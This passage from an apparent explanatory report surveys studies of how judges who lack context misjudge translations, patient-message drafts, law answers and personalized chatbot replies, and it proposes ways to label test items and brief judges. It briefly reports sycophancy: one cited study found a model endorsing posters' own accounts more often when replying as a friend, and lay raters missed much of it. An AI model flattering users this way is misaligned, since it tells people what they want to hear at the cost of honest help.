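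Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) directly tested WMT's scoring method in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*. Ten professional translators made 18,420 judgments, scoring English-to-Korean translations of news, social media posts and fiction. They saw each passage alone, in a document translated entirely by one system, and in a document assembled from several systems' translations. In the assembled documents, the level of formality or the form of a name could change from one paragraph to the next.

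Stitching the documents did not lower their scores. Isolated passages averaged 85.6 out of 100, passages in consistent documents 86.1 and passages in stitched documents 86.9. The translators did not mark appreciably more errors in the stitched documents either. Yet when Kim and colleagues showed three readers pairs of matching extracts and asked which read as the work of a single translator, the readers chose the consistent one in 87% of 102 trials.

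People could see the inconsistency but had no obvious way to report it when scoring each paragraph, because any one paragraph of a stitched document may be perfectly good. A pairwise comparison of longer passages, much like the one Läubli and colleagues used, did reveal the difference. An organizer who shows judges a whole document should therefore also ask them to judge it as a whole.

The document did have some influence on the scores. Scores for isolated passages explained 52% of the variation in the same passages' scores in stitched documents, but only 20% in consistent ones. GemTrans beat IRB-MT by 5 points on isolated passages, lost to it by 2 in consistent documents and beat it by 4 in stitched ones. With ten translations to rank, a single reversal could be chance. The human translation and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed within a point of each other in all three forms, so there was no sign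 of the gap found with whole articles in 2018.

The study covers one language pair and one scoring method, and nearly 45% of its judgments concern two chapters of fiction. Stitching also creates only inconsistency. It can't produce mistakes such as getting a pronoun wrong because the system ignored the previous sentence, and judges might well mark those as errors.

### Context that changes only the wording

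In other studies, judges who had the context and could choose freely between two texts still only slightly preferred the one that used it. Dušek and Jurčíček (2016), in *A Context-aware Natural Language Generator for Dialogue Systems*, built two versions of a program that answers questions about buses and subways in Manhattan. Both received the facts to convey, but one also received the passenger's last remark and could adapt its wording to it. If a passenger asked for "a later option", the basic version might confirm with "Next connection." and the adaptive one with "You want a later connection."

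Crowd workers saw the passenger's remark and both replies, without knowing which version had produced which, and picked the reply that sounded more natural. Across 1,000 pairs with three judgments each, the context-aware version won 52.5% of the time. Its lead over the basic version was statistically significant but only 5 points.

Dušek and Jurčíček read the judgments and found three probable reasons for the small gap. Often both replies fitted well enough, and judges then tended to prefer the more common phrasing, such as "Where do you want to go?" over "Where are you going to?" The context-aware version also tended to be brief where the context allowed, while judges seemed to prefer something more eloquent. When asked whether there was an option at 10:00 am, for example, it confirmed with just "At 10:00 am." Both versions also sometimes produced clumsy sentences, which made the votes noisier.

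The judges' preference for fuller replies, which would also favor the first reply to Maria, worked against the context-aware text here even though they could see the context. But the choice mattered little in this experiment, because both programs conveyed the same facts and the passenger would have caught the same bus. The judges were also asked about naturalness, not usefulness. No group judged the replies without the passenger's remark, so the 52.5% figure may understate how much the context helped the adaptive version.

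Mandal, Li and Ouyang (2024), in *Contextualizing Generated Citation Texts*, studied programs that write the sentences research papers use to describe earlier papers. Their baseline program received the surrounding paragraph but often wrote a generic summary of the earlier paper. One paragraph, for example, mentioned work that used one kind of grammatical analysis and continued with "while" and a gap. The baseline filled the gap by saying that the cited paper uses "syntactic information", which was equally true of the work just mentioned. The researchers then trained a version to write out the whole passage, including the missing sentence. This version named the contrasting kind of analysis, which fit the "while".

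Six graduate students compared the two versions of 60 passages and could see the surrounding text. Three students judged each passage, for a total of 180 judgments on each question.

| Question | Preferred contextualized version | Preferred baseline | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 12 | 33 | 135 |
| Relevance to the cited paper | 49 | 44 | 87 |
| Coherence with the passage | 41 | 36 | 103 |
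| Overall | 53 | 50 | 77 |

The contextualized version led by three votes in 180, which is effectively a draw, though Mandal and colleagues describe it as slightly preferred. Students in one of the two groups barely agreed with each other. The only clear margin was the baseline's lead on fluency.

The students also compared the contextualized version with the sentences that the papers' authors had written. On relevance, they preferred the program's sentence 38 times and the author's 13 times, and saw no difference in the other 129 judgments. The researchers suggest that this may be because the authors could draw on the whole of the paper they were citing, while the program and the students had seen only its abstract. If so, the students had plenty of context but lacked the part that would have shown why the author's sentence was relevant, and they favored the program's sentence, which was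 based on the same abstract they had seen, as the argument about averages predicts.

### Which tasks show large shifts

Among these studies, the largest shift in human verdicts from changing only what the judges saw was in translation adequacy, where showing them whole articles raised the human translator's win rate by 13 points, excluding ties. By the same measure, giving people the context for unchanged chatbot answers moved the win rate by about 5 points for one pair of models and by less than 1 point for the other two pairs. The translation experiment comes closest to a direct test, but no study here had comparable groups of people, one with the context and one without, judge the same tailored text against the same generic one.

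Verdicts are most likely to change a lot when the context can reveal an error and only one of the two writers used it. Giving one app three names is a mistake, and so is promising Maria regional slides, but a reader can't detect either from a single sentence or message. The same should be true of errors in replies in a long correspondence, new sections of an existing document and reports that have to match earlier figures. It is probably also true of medical and legal questions, because one fact about a patient or a contract can make an otherwise good answer wrong.

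Verdicts are likely to change little when the context affects only phrasing, as with the bus replies, or when both writers had the same context, as human translators and the best translation systems do today. The same should hold for many personalized replies, if the personal details add little to the answer. For such tasks, showing judges the context gives them more to read and may mostly confirm the blind win rate.

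## Choosing test items without removing those that depend on context

An organizer who knows that the judges won't have the context may test only on items that don't need it. The judges can then choose correctly, but the selection of items can still favor a context-naive generator, because it leaves out the work on which a context-aware writer has the most to offer. The same happens if organizers collect items from a source where few depend on context, or if they include items that do but tell the writers to leave the context out.

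Suppose a share d of the items depend on context, and a system wins a share c of comparisons on those items and a share s on the rest. Its win rate on all items is (1 − d)s + dc. An organizer who drops the context-dependent items reports s, which is too high by d(s − c). For example, if 35% of a company's emails depend on context, and an assistant wins 30% of comparisons on those and 60% on the rest, its true win rate is 49.5%, but the organizer would report 60%.

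### Patient messages that depend on the chart

Some American health systems now use AI to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through a secure website called a patient portal. Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, tested such drafts at New York University's health system in late 2023. Sixteen primary care physicians rated replies by GPT-4 and by clinic staff without knowing which was which. They scored each reply separately instead of choosing between two, but the researchers still had to decide which items to include, as they would in a pairwise evaluation.

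They reviewed 112 patient messages for their first survey and excluded 53 because the physicians would have needed outside information, such as lab values or medication names, to judge the replies. For the second survey, they excluded 146 of 464 for the same reason. In total, they removed 199 of 576 messages, or about 35%. The physicians then rated replies to a random selection of the remaining messages.

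| | AI replies | Staff replies | Difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of information (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.41 | No |
| Communication style (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.38 | Yes |
| Better than starting from a blank page | 69% | 65% | No |

Excluding these messages was reasonable, since a physician who can't see a patient's potassium level can't say whether a reply about it is correct. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found that two of 23 studies, including Small and colleagues' study, left out such messages, and describe the purpose as keeping the evaluation fair. But the ratings apply only to messages that someone who doesn't know the patient could judge, and Small and colleagues do not list the exclusions among their study's limitations.

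It is unclear whether the exclusions helped the AI or the staff. The AI had some context, because the software added recent test results to its instructions for messages about lab work and the patient's current medications for refill requests. It may have done well on some of the excluded messages. The staff could consult the whole chart and may have known the patient, but they were busy, and the physicians most often faulted the staff's weaker replies for being incomplete.

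The researchers kept roughly two-thirds of the messages, so to match the AI overall, the staff would have needed a lead on the excluded third about twice as large as the AI's lead on the rest. On quality of information, that is about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, which is quite possible for messages about test results and medications. On communication style, it is more than 0.6 points, which is less likely because a reader can judge tone fairly well without the chart. The AI's one clear advantage was therefore on the measure that the exclusions were least likely to affect.

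Small and colleagues were surprised that the staff did not use their knowledge of patients to write more empathetically than the AI. Of the replies they considered usable, the physicians described 52% of the AI's and 38% of the staff's as personalized. But these ratings are weak evidence that the staff didn't use what they knew, because someone who has never met the patient can tell only whether a reply sounds personal. A brief reply that relied on something the patient had said at the last visit might have seemed impersonal to the raters even if the patient found it considerate.

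Screening also misses some messages that depend on context. "Are my results normal?" plainly refers to something the judge can't see, but a screener who read only Maria's email asking for the survey slides would keep it in the test, because its dependence on context isn't obvious. The 199 excluded messages are therefore best treated as a minimum count of those that depend on context.

### What happened when staff could use the drafts

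*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a later audit in the same health system with several of the same researchers, examined computer logs for 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the logs covered more than 55,000 messages, and when the system displayed a draft, staff chose to start from it 19.4% of the time. The audit might seem to show what the ratings had missed.

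That is far below the 69% of AI replies that physicians had preferred to a blank page, but the two figures measure different things. The raters had already read the draft when they gave their opinion, whereas staff at work had to decide whether it was worth reading. The system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Use rose from 12% to 20% during the audit, after the researchers improved the AI's instructions. Physicians favored short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

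The staff also never received drafts written by colleagues, which they might have ignored just as often. Hu and colleagues found similarly low use in other live trials, averaging no more than 20%, and noted that few studies had examined why clinicians who liked the drafts so rarely used them. Missing context could be part of the reason, but the audit can't separate it from the effort of checking a draft or a preference for one's own wording.

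*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger collection of real messages, with 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system in the northeastern United States. The study set aside 144,000 of these as training data and tested AI drafts on three sets, two with 300 real messages each and one with 100 partly synthetic messages. The AI received a summary of each patient's chart, with age, sex, medical problems, recent visits and medications.

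A model judge compared each draft with one clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, to estimate how much editing the draft would need. The researchers did not ask anyone which reply was better. A draft's score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep and R is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contains. The best systems scored 0.25 and 0.26, which the researchers interpret as saving about a quarter of the editing.

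When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it also scored low, at 0.24. The measure therefore mostly reflects the many acceptable ways to answer a patient, and a low score does not mean that a draft ignored the patient's circumstances.

The study is not a real-world test of the ratings in New York either. According to the paper, the hospital network did not allow the models to be used on live messages, and the researchers did not time any editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* nevertheless describes the study as an evaluation of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, and warns that editing might take longer than writing.

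It found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small open-weight models with no special instructions did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft said the drug might require changes to her diet, while a physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

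When the writer lacks a crucial fact, it is often best to ask the patient. But if a test ends after one reply, the judge never sees the patient's answer and has little basis for telling whether the question was useful. A draft with an explanation and a plan can look more complete than one that asks a question. An organizer who drops every message that needs more information removes many of the cases in which a good writer would ask for it.

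### Questions written for strangers

The best-known comparison of medical replies, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), used no patient charts. Its 195 questions came from a public Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer medical questions. Health professionals compared each doctor's answer with ChatGPT's, both unlabeled, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 judgments.

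ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, but length probably doesn't fully explain the judges' preference. Even when the doctor's answer was among the longest quarter, the judges preferred ChatGPT's 62% of the time. They also saw the entire question, which was nearly all the information either writer had, so they were reasonably well informed for comparing answers on the forum.

Applying the result to doctors writing to their own patients is a problem, because a person who posts on a public forum knows that the reader is a stranger and has to explain the situation. The forum questions averaged 180 words, while the real portal messages in Seegmiller and colleagues' two test sets averaged 69 and 83, perhaps partly because patients expected their clinic to know the background. Ayers and colleagues had guessed that questions sent to a clinic might be longer. They do acknowledge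 that doctors may draw on an established relationship with a patient, and that the forum questions did not represent common requests about test results, refills and treatment plans.

They used the forum because privacy law prevented them from giving the chatbot real patient messages, and they feared that removing identifying details would change the questions. Many later researchers faced the same constraint. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. A simulated message contains only the background its writer thought to include, and a de-identified one may have lost the detail that determined the right reply. Either kind can make a test less dependent on context, even if the organizers exclude no items.

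### Law answers that suit any class

Organizers can also leave context out of the texts themselves. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, studied short answers to contract law questions of the kind first-year students ask. Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools supplied questions, and the researchers selected 40. The professors all taught from the same casebook. Each answered ten questions written by colleagues, taking no more than about three minutes per answer and avoiding research where possible. Two AI systems answered all 40.

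The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who had written the answers. Each time, they had to choose the answer they would rather give to a student, and ties were not allowed. Against professors' answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 75.92% of comparisons, and NotebookLM, a Google system that could consult the casebook, won 74.75%. Each of the sixteen professors preferred the AI answer in at least 56% of these comparisons.

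Judges also flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning, although the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%. These results are for models from August 2025. When Salinas and colleagues later used a model judge to compare more systems, all the systems ranked above the professors, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first.

To make the comparison fair across 14 schools, the researchers kept references to a particular professor's lectures or slides out of the answers. They also avoided niche subjects that some classes might not cover, and did not give the AI systems any course transcripts. Without these rules, a judge might have read "remember the roofing example from Tuesday" without knowing whether it was helpful. Such a remark would also have suggested that a person wrote the answer. But the rules removed much of what a professor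 could have added by knowing the class.

One of the 40 questions was simply "Can you explain UCC 2-207?" UCC 2-207 is a notoriously difficult rule about contracts in which the buyer's and seller's forms disagree. A colleague who has never met the student can only sensibly give a general explanation. The student's own professor might know that the class had just spent an hour on the rule, that most students had confused two of its subsections, and which example had finally helped. That professor's best answer might be two sentences long and make little sense to anyone else.

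### What the law professors' agreement can show

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard. As one of several kinds of evidence, they tested whether style could explain the result. They measured each answer's length, readability and structure, along with signs of nuance, confidence, legal citation and teaching technique, and used the differences between answers to predict which would win. The AI answers won more often than predicted, and the gap was largest where the predicted win rate was lowest.

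This makes it unlikely that the professors were just rewarding length or polish, but missing context can still favor a general answer, whatever its style.

Professors who judged the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about particular cases or statutes, and 65% on hypothetical cases and on questions about doctrine. These rates were generally well above the minimum possible given Gemini's win rates.

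That comparison is lenient, however, because two professors who each picked Gemini's answer at random 75.9% of the time would agree in about 63% of cases. Measured roughly against that figure, the evidence of a shared standard is strong for policy questions and slight for hypotheticals and doctrine. Salinas and colleagues report that a second analysis, using correlations between judges, also supports their view. They also found that professors whose own answers did well were about as likely as the others to prefer the AI.

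Even perfect agreement among judges would not show that an answer suited a particular class. All the judges of the leave policy pages could wrongly pick the general one. Salinas and colleagues say they looked for a standard independent of any course and did not model one instructor's preferences. They acknowledge that the AI answers might be only "good enough" for professors with distinctive approaches, which their design could not test directly.

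NotebookLM had the casebook and Gemini did not, yet NotebookLM won only about 40% of their direct comparisons, and 42% when the casebook contained the answer. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training may already have covered the material, that long documents can distract a model, or that NotebookLM's built-in instructions may have made its answers worse. If Gemini's training covered first-year contract law, the casebook gave NotebookLM little that Gemini lacked, and the result would not show that context adds nothing in general. A transcript of last Tuesday's class would be different, because no model could have been trained on it. The researchers propose giving AI tutors such material, but did not test this.

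The design supports a narrower but still important conclusion that, for a general question about contract law, these professors would usually rather give a student the AI's answer than a colleague's quick one. The professors knew their own students and could reject an answer that would confuse them, so they were not judging entirely without context. But each professor answered as a substitute teacher, so the study did not compare the AI with a teacher who knew the class. It also did not measure what students learned.

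### Labeling items and reporting exclusions

A better procedure starts by drawing the items at random, or taking a consecutive run, before anyone checks whether outsiders could judge them. Someone who has the context should then label each item by how much its best answer depends on that context. To decide, they can ask whether a different but plausible background would change the best answer to the same request. It would for Maria's email, because the right reply depends on what she and her colleague had agreed.

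Three labels are probably enough for sorting test items: the best answer is much the same in any likely situation, the context improves the answer without changing its substance, or the context changes what the answer should say. The person labeling the items should not have seen the competing texts or the results, and a second person should label a sample to check that the categories are clear. Both need to see the context as well as the request, or they will put Maria's email in the wrong group.

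Two studies offer partial precedents for labeling test items by their dependence on context. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, recorded whether each of 70 consecutive queries to a hospital's drug information service concerned a particular patient, and 68 did. Salinas and colleagues labeled their questions by type and by whether the casebook contained the answer, then reported win rates for each group. If they had kept questions that depended on a particular class, they could have labeled that dependence in the same way.

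Organizers should keep as many context-dependent items as possible and give judges the missing information. Small and colleagues' AI automatically received recent test results and medication lists for some messages, so showing physicians the same information might have made it possible to keep some of the excluded items. If privacy or cost makes this impossible, organizers should report how many items they reviewed, how many they excluded from each group, and why. They should also publish any instructions that told the writers what to leave out.

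Suppose a company compares two email assistants on 300 consecutive emails and has to exclude 30 because the earlier correspondence is confidential. The first assistant's results might look like this:

| How context affects the best reply | Emails drawn | Excluded | Compared | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no effect | 180 | 0 | 180 | 108 | 60% |
| Improves it | 70 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
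| Changes what it should say | 50 | 20 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| All emails | 300 | 30 | 270 | 147 | 54% |

The overall figure of 54% underweights the group with the most exclusions. Weighting each group's win rate by the number of emails originally drawn lowers the figure to just under 53%, but this still assumes that the excluded emails resemble the others in their group. Without that assumption, the company can say only that the assistant would have won between 147 and 177 of the 300 comparisons, or 49% to 59%. The 30 exclusions therefore leave the overall winner in doubt, which a reader who saw only the 54% could not know.

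The group win rates are more useful for choosing an assistant. A company that mainly answers routine inquiries from new customers might reasonably pick the first, while Maria's department should probably prefer the other. But the last group has only 30 comparisons, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. If those emails matter most, the company should collect more of them and weight each group by its real share when calculating the overall figure.

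Without that weighting, a test with extra context-dependent items would be biased in the opposite direction. Malaviya and colleagues' main results, for example, cover only requests that needed context. That was sensible for studying the effect of context, but the results don't represent chatbot requests in general.

Labels also don't make up for missing context. If the judges can't see the earlier correspondence, the win rate calculated from their verdicts on the last group may be badly wrong, and the labels only show which verdicts to distrust. Measuring the error requires verdicts on the same items from judges who can see the correspondence and judges who can't.

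## Choosing judges who can tell whether a text fits

An organizer who keeps the context-dependent items still has to find people who can judge them. There are usually four kinds of candidates. The requester is the person who made the request, such as Maria. A stand-in reads a briefing and judges on the requester's behalf. A subject expert knows the field but not the requester. A crowd worker is a member of the public whom the organizer recruits online and pays by the hour.

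| Judge | Context they bring | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | The purpose, the history and their own preferences, including things they wouldn't think to write down | Reaching them and protecting their privacy | Missing factual errors, welcoming flattery, changing their mind |
| Stand-in | Whatever the briefing contains | Writing and reading the briefing | Guessing at what the briefing leaves out, getting tired |
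| Subject expert | The facts and standards of the field | High pay and short supply | Choosing what is usually right over what is right in this case |
| Crowd worker | General knowledge | Low pay, but several judges per item | Missing specialist errors, falling back on style |

### Requesters compared with strangers

The most direct comparison of requesters with other judges comes from web search. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) collected 23,530 searches that paid assessors contributed from their own Google histories. Assessors later saw two lists of ten results for a search and picked the list they would prefer if they had made the search. The screen didn't show where the lists came from or whether the search was the assessor's own.

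In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one list worse, in one case by dropping the third word of each search, so that "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" lost "Mastercard". In all five, the owners of the searches favored the better list more consistently than strangers did. Owners and strangers came from the same pool of assessors, so a difference in skill is an unlikely explanation. Owners also did better when nine of the ten results in each list came from beyond Google's first page, which makes it less likely that they did better because they recognized results they had seen before.

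A sixth experiment tested a real change to Google's ranking. Assessors had disliked the change in earlier tests, although live traffic suggested it made little difference to users. Strangers disliked it again, while owners were roughly neutral. This is only one case, and Google kept the details secret, but the strangers' verdict could have led the company to reject a harmless change.

Other research on search engines suggests that the choice of judge may not matter much. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight academics rejudge the passages in a widely used test of search systems. The overlap between different judges' verdicts was only 0.15, where 1 is complete agreement. Yet ranking the systems by the new verdicts gave nearly the same order as before (rank correlation 0.897), although a few systems dropped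 considerably.

Presumably the judges' disagreements mostly had little to do with which system had found a passage, so they canceled out. But those systems all worked from the same short query, and none knew anything about the user that the judges did not. When only one writer has the context, judges who lack it tend to make errors that favor the other writer, so the errors don't cancel out.

Expertise can replace some of the requester's knowledge. In *Relevance assessment*, Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues compared people who had devised search topics with other experts and with non-experts, and found low agreement between the groups. According to Chouldechova and Mease, the experts' judgments were still closer than the non-experts' to those of the people who devised the topics.

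### Personalized replies judged by strangers

Personalized chatbot replies are harder to judge, because a judge has to decide whether facts about someone improve an answer to that person. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* used three judges, who were crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific paid about $18 an hour. They saw only a marginal benefit from tailoring.

The replies were tailored to facts about people other than the judges. A language model had inferred these facts from those people's chat histories, and the researchers then attached them to questions from a separate collection. These people had never asked the questions, so no requester could have judged the replies.

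For each fact, the workers rated their preference between the two replies given that fact from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral and higher scores favored the personalized reply. The average was 3.18, and in 54.6% of cases they rated the personalized reply no better than the generic one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above 3, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored below 3.

The workers saw little benefit from the tailoring, even though asking about one fact at a time should have drawn their attention to it. However, they had to guess how much a stranger would value the tailoring, and their ratings agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31. The paper concludes that the user should ideally be the judge.

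### Personalized replies judged by the people they were for

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did have the users themselves judge the replies. Its participants also came from Prolific and earned $14 an hour, so hiring the people who made the requests doesn't necessarily cost more than hiring strangers. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce a profile and a list of recent queries, then added events from the past month. One of three models answered each query twice, once with nine of these "memories" and once without any. Participants compared the two unlabeled replies and chose the one they would rather receive.

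After the researchers removed incomplete and careless work, 821 judgments from 87 people remained. The table breaks down the verdicts first by the instructions for using memories, and then by model under the ordinary instructions.

| | Preferred reply with memories | Preferred reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
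| Use memories where relevant (ordinary instructions) | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary instructions | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary instructions | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary instructions | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

Under ordinary instructions, people were almost evenly split between replies that used memories about their lives and replies that any user might have received. They liked the memories less when the instructions encouraged the model to use them more. Their preference also depended heavily on the model. Excluding ties, replies without memories won about two-thirds of comparisons for Gemini but fewer than half for GPT and Claude.

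For each participant, a language model had reviewed 100 pairs of replies and kept the 15 in which the memories made the largest difference, so these percentages don't describe chatbot use in general. We also can't tell from the results whether requesters judge personalized replies differently than strangers do, because the two studies used different questions and replies. Both groups would need to judge the same pairs, as Chouldechova and Mease's assessors did.

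### When the generic text deserves to win

The participants in the memory study knew their own circumstances, and many still chose the generic reply. A likely reason is that context can make a text worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for three such harms: irrelevant personalization, sycophantic bias (telling users what they want to hear) and preference narrowing (giving a smaller range of useful answers because the system knows the user's tastes).

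For example, someone who once asked for explanations suited to their profession may now want a general overview. Applying the old preference would make the reply more personal but less useful. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* suggests that models often make this kind of mistake. When asked which facts about a user should affect an answer, people picked about 20% and models picked 40% to 60%. One small model treated a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

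Two examples from the memory study show that the effects can be mixed. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The reply written without memories asked what "them" meant. The reply written with memories used a saved plan to watch a Spider-Man trilogy and suggested one film a night, and the participant slightly preferred it. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The reply with memories suggested noon, because the user was usually most productive then, but the participant strongly preferred the generic reply. The participant gave no reason, and the generic schedule was also fuller, with time for a last check in the morning.

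When generic text wins, the evaluation may be at fault because a judge who didn't know the context missed the strengths of the tailored text, or the tailored text may have been worse. The second explanation is more likely if requesters who know the context also prefer the generic text. An organizer who assumes that tailored text is better and treats every generic win as an error will end up rewarding systems for mentioning personal details.

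But evidence about personal details doesn't apply to every kind of context. Someone who works best at noon can still use a schedule that ignores this, whereas a reply to Maria that ignores the agreement about the regional figures is wrong. Requesters' indifference to optional personal touches doesn't excuse an assistant that breaks such an agreement.

### What requesters miss

Requesters can also be wrong about what is good for them or inconsistent about what they like. Ten participants in the memory study judged 75 of their pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time, more often for strong preferences (73.9%) than for slight ones (58.6%).

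This small sample gives a rough idea of how noisy a requester's verdict is. If each person has a stable preference and each verdict independently matches it with the same probability, that probability is about 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If people really preferred one system in 70% of cases, they would then choose it in only 62%. Adding requesters would make the 62% estimate more precise but would not correct it to 70%.

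Requesters may also favor length and layout. The researchers found that the two strongest predictors of the clearest preferences were a reply having more headings and being longer than the other. Both were stronger predictors than the relevance of the memories to the query.

Factual errors are a more serious problem, because people often ask a question when they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether a reply is correct. Maria would see at once that the reply promising regional slides was wrong. But if a reply told her that the double counting had affected 40 responses when it had affected 400, she might accept it, while the analyst who had checked the data would not.

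They may also welcome agreement they would be better off without. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once with no special role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. It endorsed the poster's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist.

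Ninety-four American adults rated a sample of the replies and found all three versions about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4. The researchers also asked them to look for specific behaviors, including agreement with the poster's explanation or moral view. Two clinically trained raters had both confirmed 30 instances of such agreement, but only 18 of these were spotted by a majority of the adults.

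Those adults were strangers to the posters, so the study is only indirect evidence about requesters. Someone who has written an angry post about a friend has even more reason to like a reply that takes their side, so requesters may well do no better. The trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, and they couldn't know whether the poster's friend had behaved badly. An expert can recognize that a reply takes sides, but deciding whether it should may require facts that only the people involved have.

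### Judging as someone else

If the requester isn't available, organizers often ask someone else to imagine being that person. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *From Feelings to Metrics*, as part of a study of "vibe-testing", in which users informally try models on their own tasks. Of the 51 mostly technical people they surveyed, 82% had vibe-tested models, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its test scores suggested.

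The researchers automated the practice and checked the results with six graduate students, who compared pairs of coding answers from the standpoint of either a novice or an advanced developer. Some answers responded to ordinary test prompts and others to prompts rewritten around that user's needs. The students agreed with one another in 94.4% of cases on the ordinary prompts and in 40.0% on the personalized ones.

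Each student spent about an hour on 12 comparisons, judging seven qualities in each. They called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive" (presumably meaning exhausting). Several admitted skimming long answers and relying on rules of thumb. They also struggled to tell whether an answer met technical requests they didn't share or fully understand, such as one for a particular kind of algorithm analysis.

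The sample is very small. Itzhak and colleagues report that only 8 of the 32 comparisons used personalized prompts and that the 40.0% figure rests on 24 pairs of verdicts, and they call the result inconclusive. Taking another person's standpoint can't be the whole difficulty, because the students also did this for the ordinary prompts and nearly always agreed. The ordinary comparisons may have been easier. It is fairly obvious that a novice wants explanations and an advanced developer wants brevity, but harder to say whether a beginner would benefit from the analogy with survey data that one personalized prompt requested.

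A larger study, *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), also found low agreement. Pairs of annotators paid $12 an hour read 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system they thought the user would find more satisfying. They agreed 47.4% of the time. When neither declared a tie, they agreed 65.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Neither study could show whether the stand-ins were right about the person they represented. Itzhak and colleagues invented their users, so they couldn't check the stand-ins' judgments with them, and the dialogue study compared its annotators only with one another and with model judges. Agreement among stand-ins doesn't settle whether they are right, because they may share a stereotype of novices, or they may disagree while each is right about some real novices.

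### Matching the judge to the question

The requester is the best judge of whether a text served its purpose. An expert is better at judging whether it is correct or safe, if they also see the details of the case. A stand-in who has the relevant documents can check whether a text follows an earlier agreement or a house rule. Crowd workers can judge whether a text is clear and readable, but not whether it suits a particular requester they don't know.

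Organizers can often recruit requesters by asking crowd workers to bring their own requests, as in the search and memory studies. This works for everyday questions but not for a company's internal email, for which organizers need the people who sent or received it. It also wastes work. Chouldechova and Mease could use only 39% to 55% of the searches in each experiment because they needed verdicts from both the owner and at least one stranger, and many assessors didn't respond.

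When a text needs to be both useful and accurate, the requester should choose between the texts, and an expert should separately check them for errors. The organizers can then report how often the requester's choice contained a serious mistake. Combining the two judgments into one score would hide this, because a system that produces pleasing but false texts could score the same as one whose texts are slightly less pleasing but always accurate.

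### Briefing a stand-in

The requester should write the briefing, or at least approve it, before seeing the competing texts. Otherwise they may tailor it to the text they like. The briefing should cover what the text is for, what the requester already knows and what would make the text useless. Maria's might read: "I need the slides to prepare for Thursday's meeting. One regional office counted some responses twice, and we agreed to leave out the regional figures until someone corrects them."

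Search researchers have long given judges short descriptions of this kind. Parry and colleagues repeated an older study in which the descriptions averaged about 65 words. The judges' verdicts overlapped by 0.36 in the older study and by 0.15 in the new one, which had no descriptions. The studies also differed in other ways, such as text length and the number of grades, so the descriptions may explain only part of the gap.

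Maria might forget to mention the agreement for the briefing because it seems obvious to her, so the stand-in should also see the relevant correspondence and be able to answer "can't tell" when something seems to be missing. Itzhak and colleagues advise leaving a preference unspecified if there is no evidence for it, so the briefing shouldn't describe Maria as minding brusque replies if nobody knows whether she does.

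Showing judges examples of the requester's past choices may also help, especially with the reasons for them. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models predicted a person's verdicts better when given some of that person's earlier verdicts, and that adding the person's explanations helped most. People may not learn from such examples in the same way, but including a few takes little effort.

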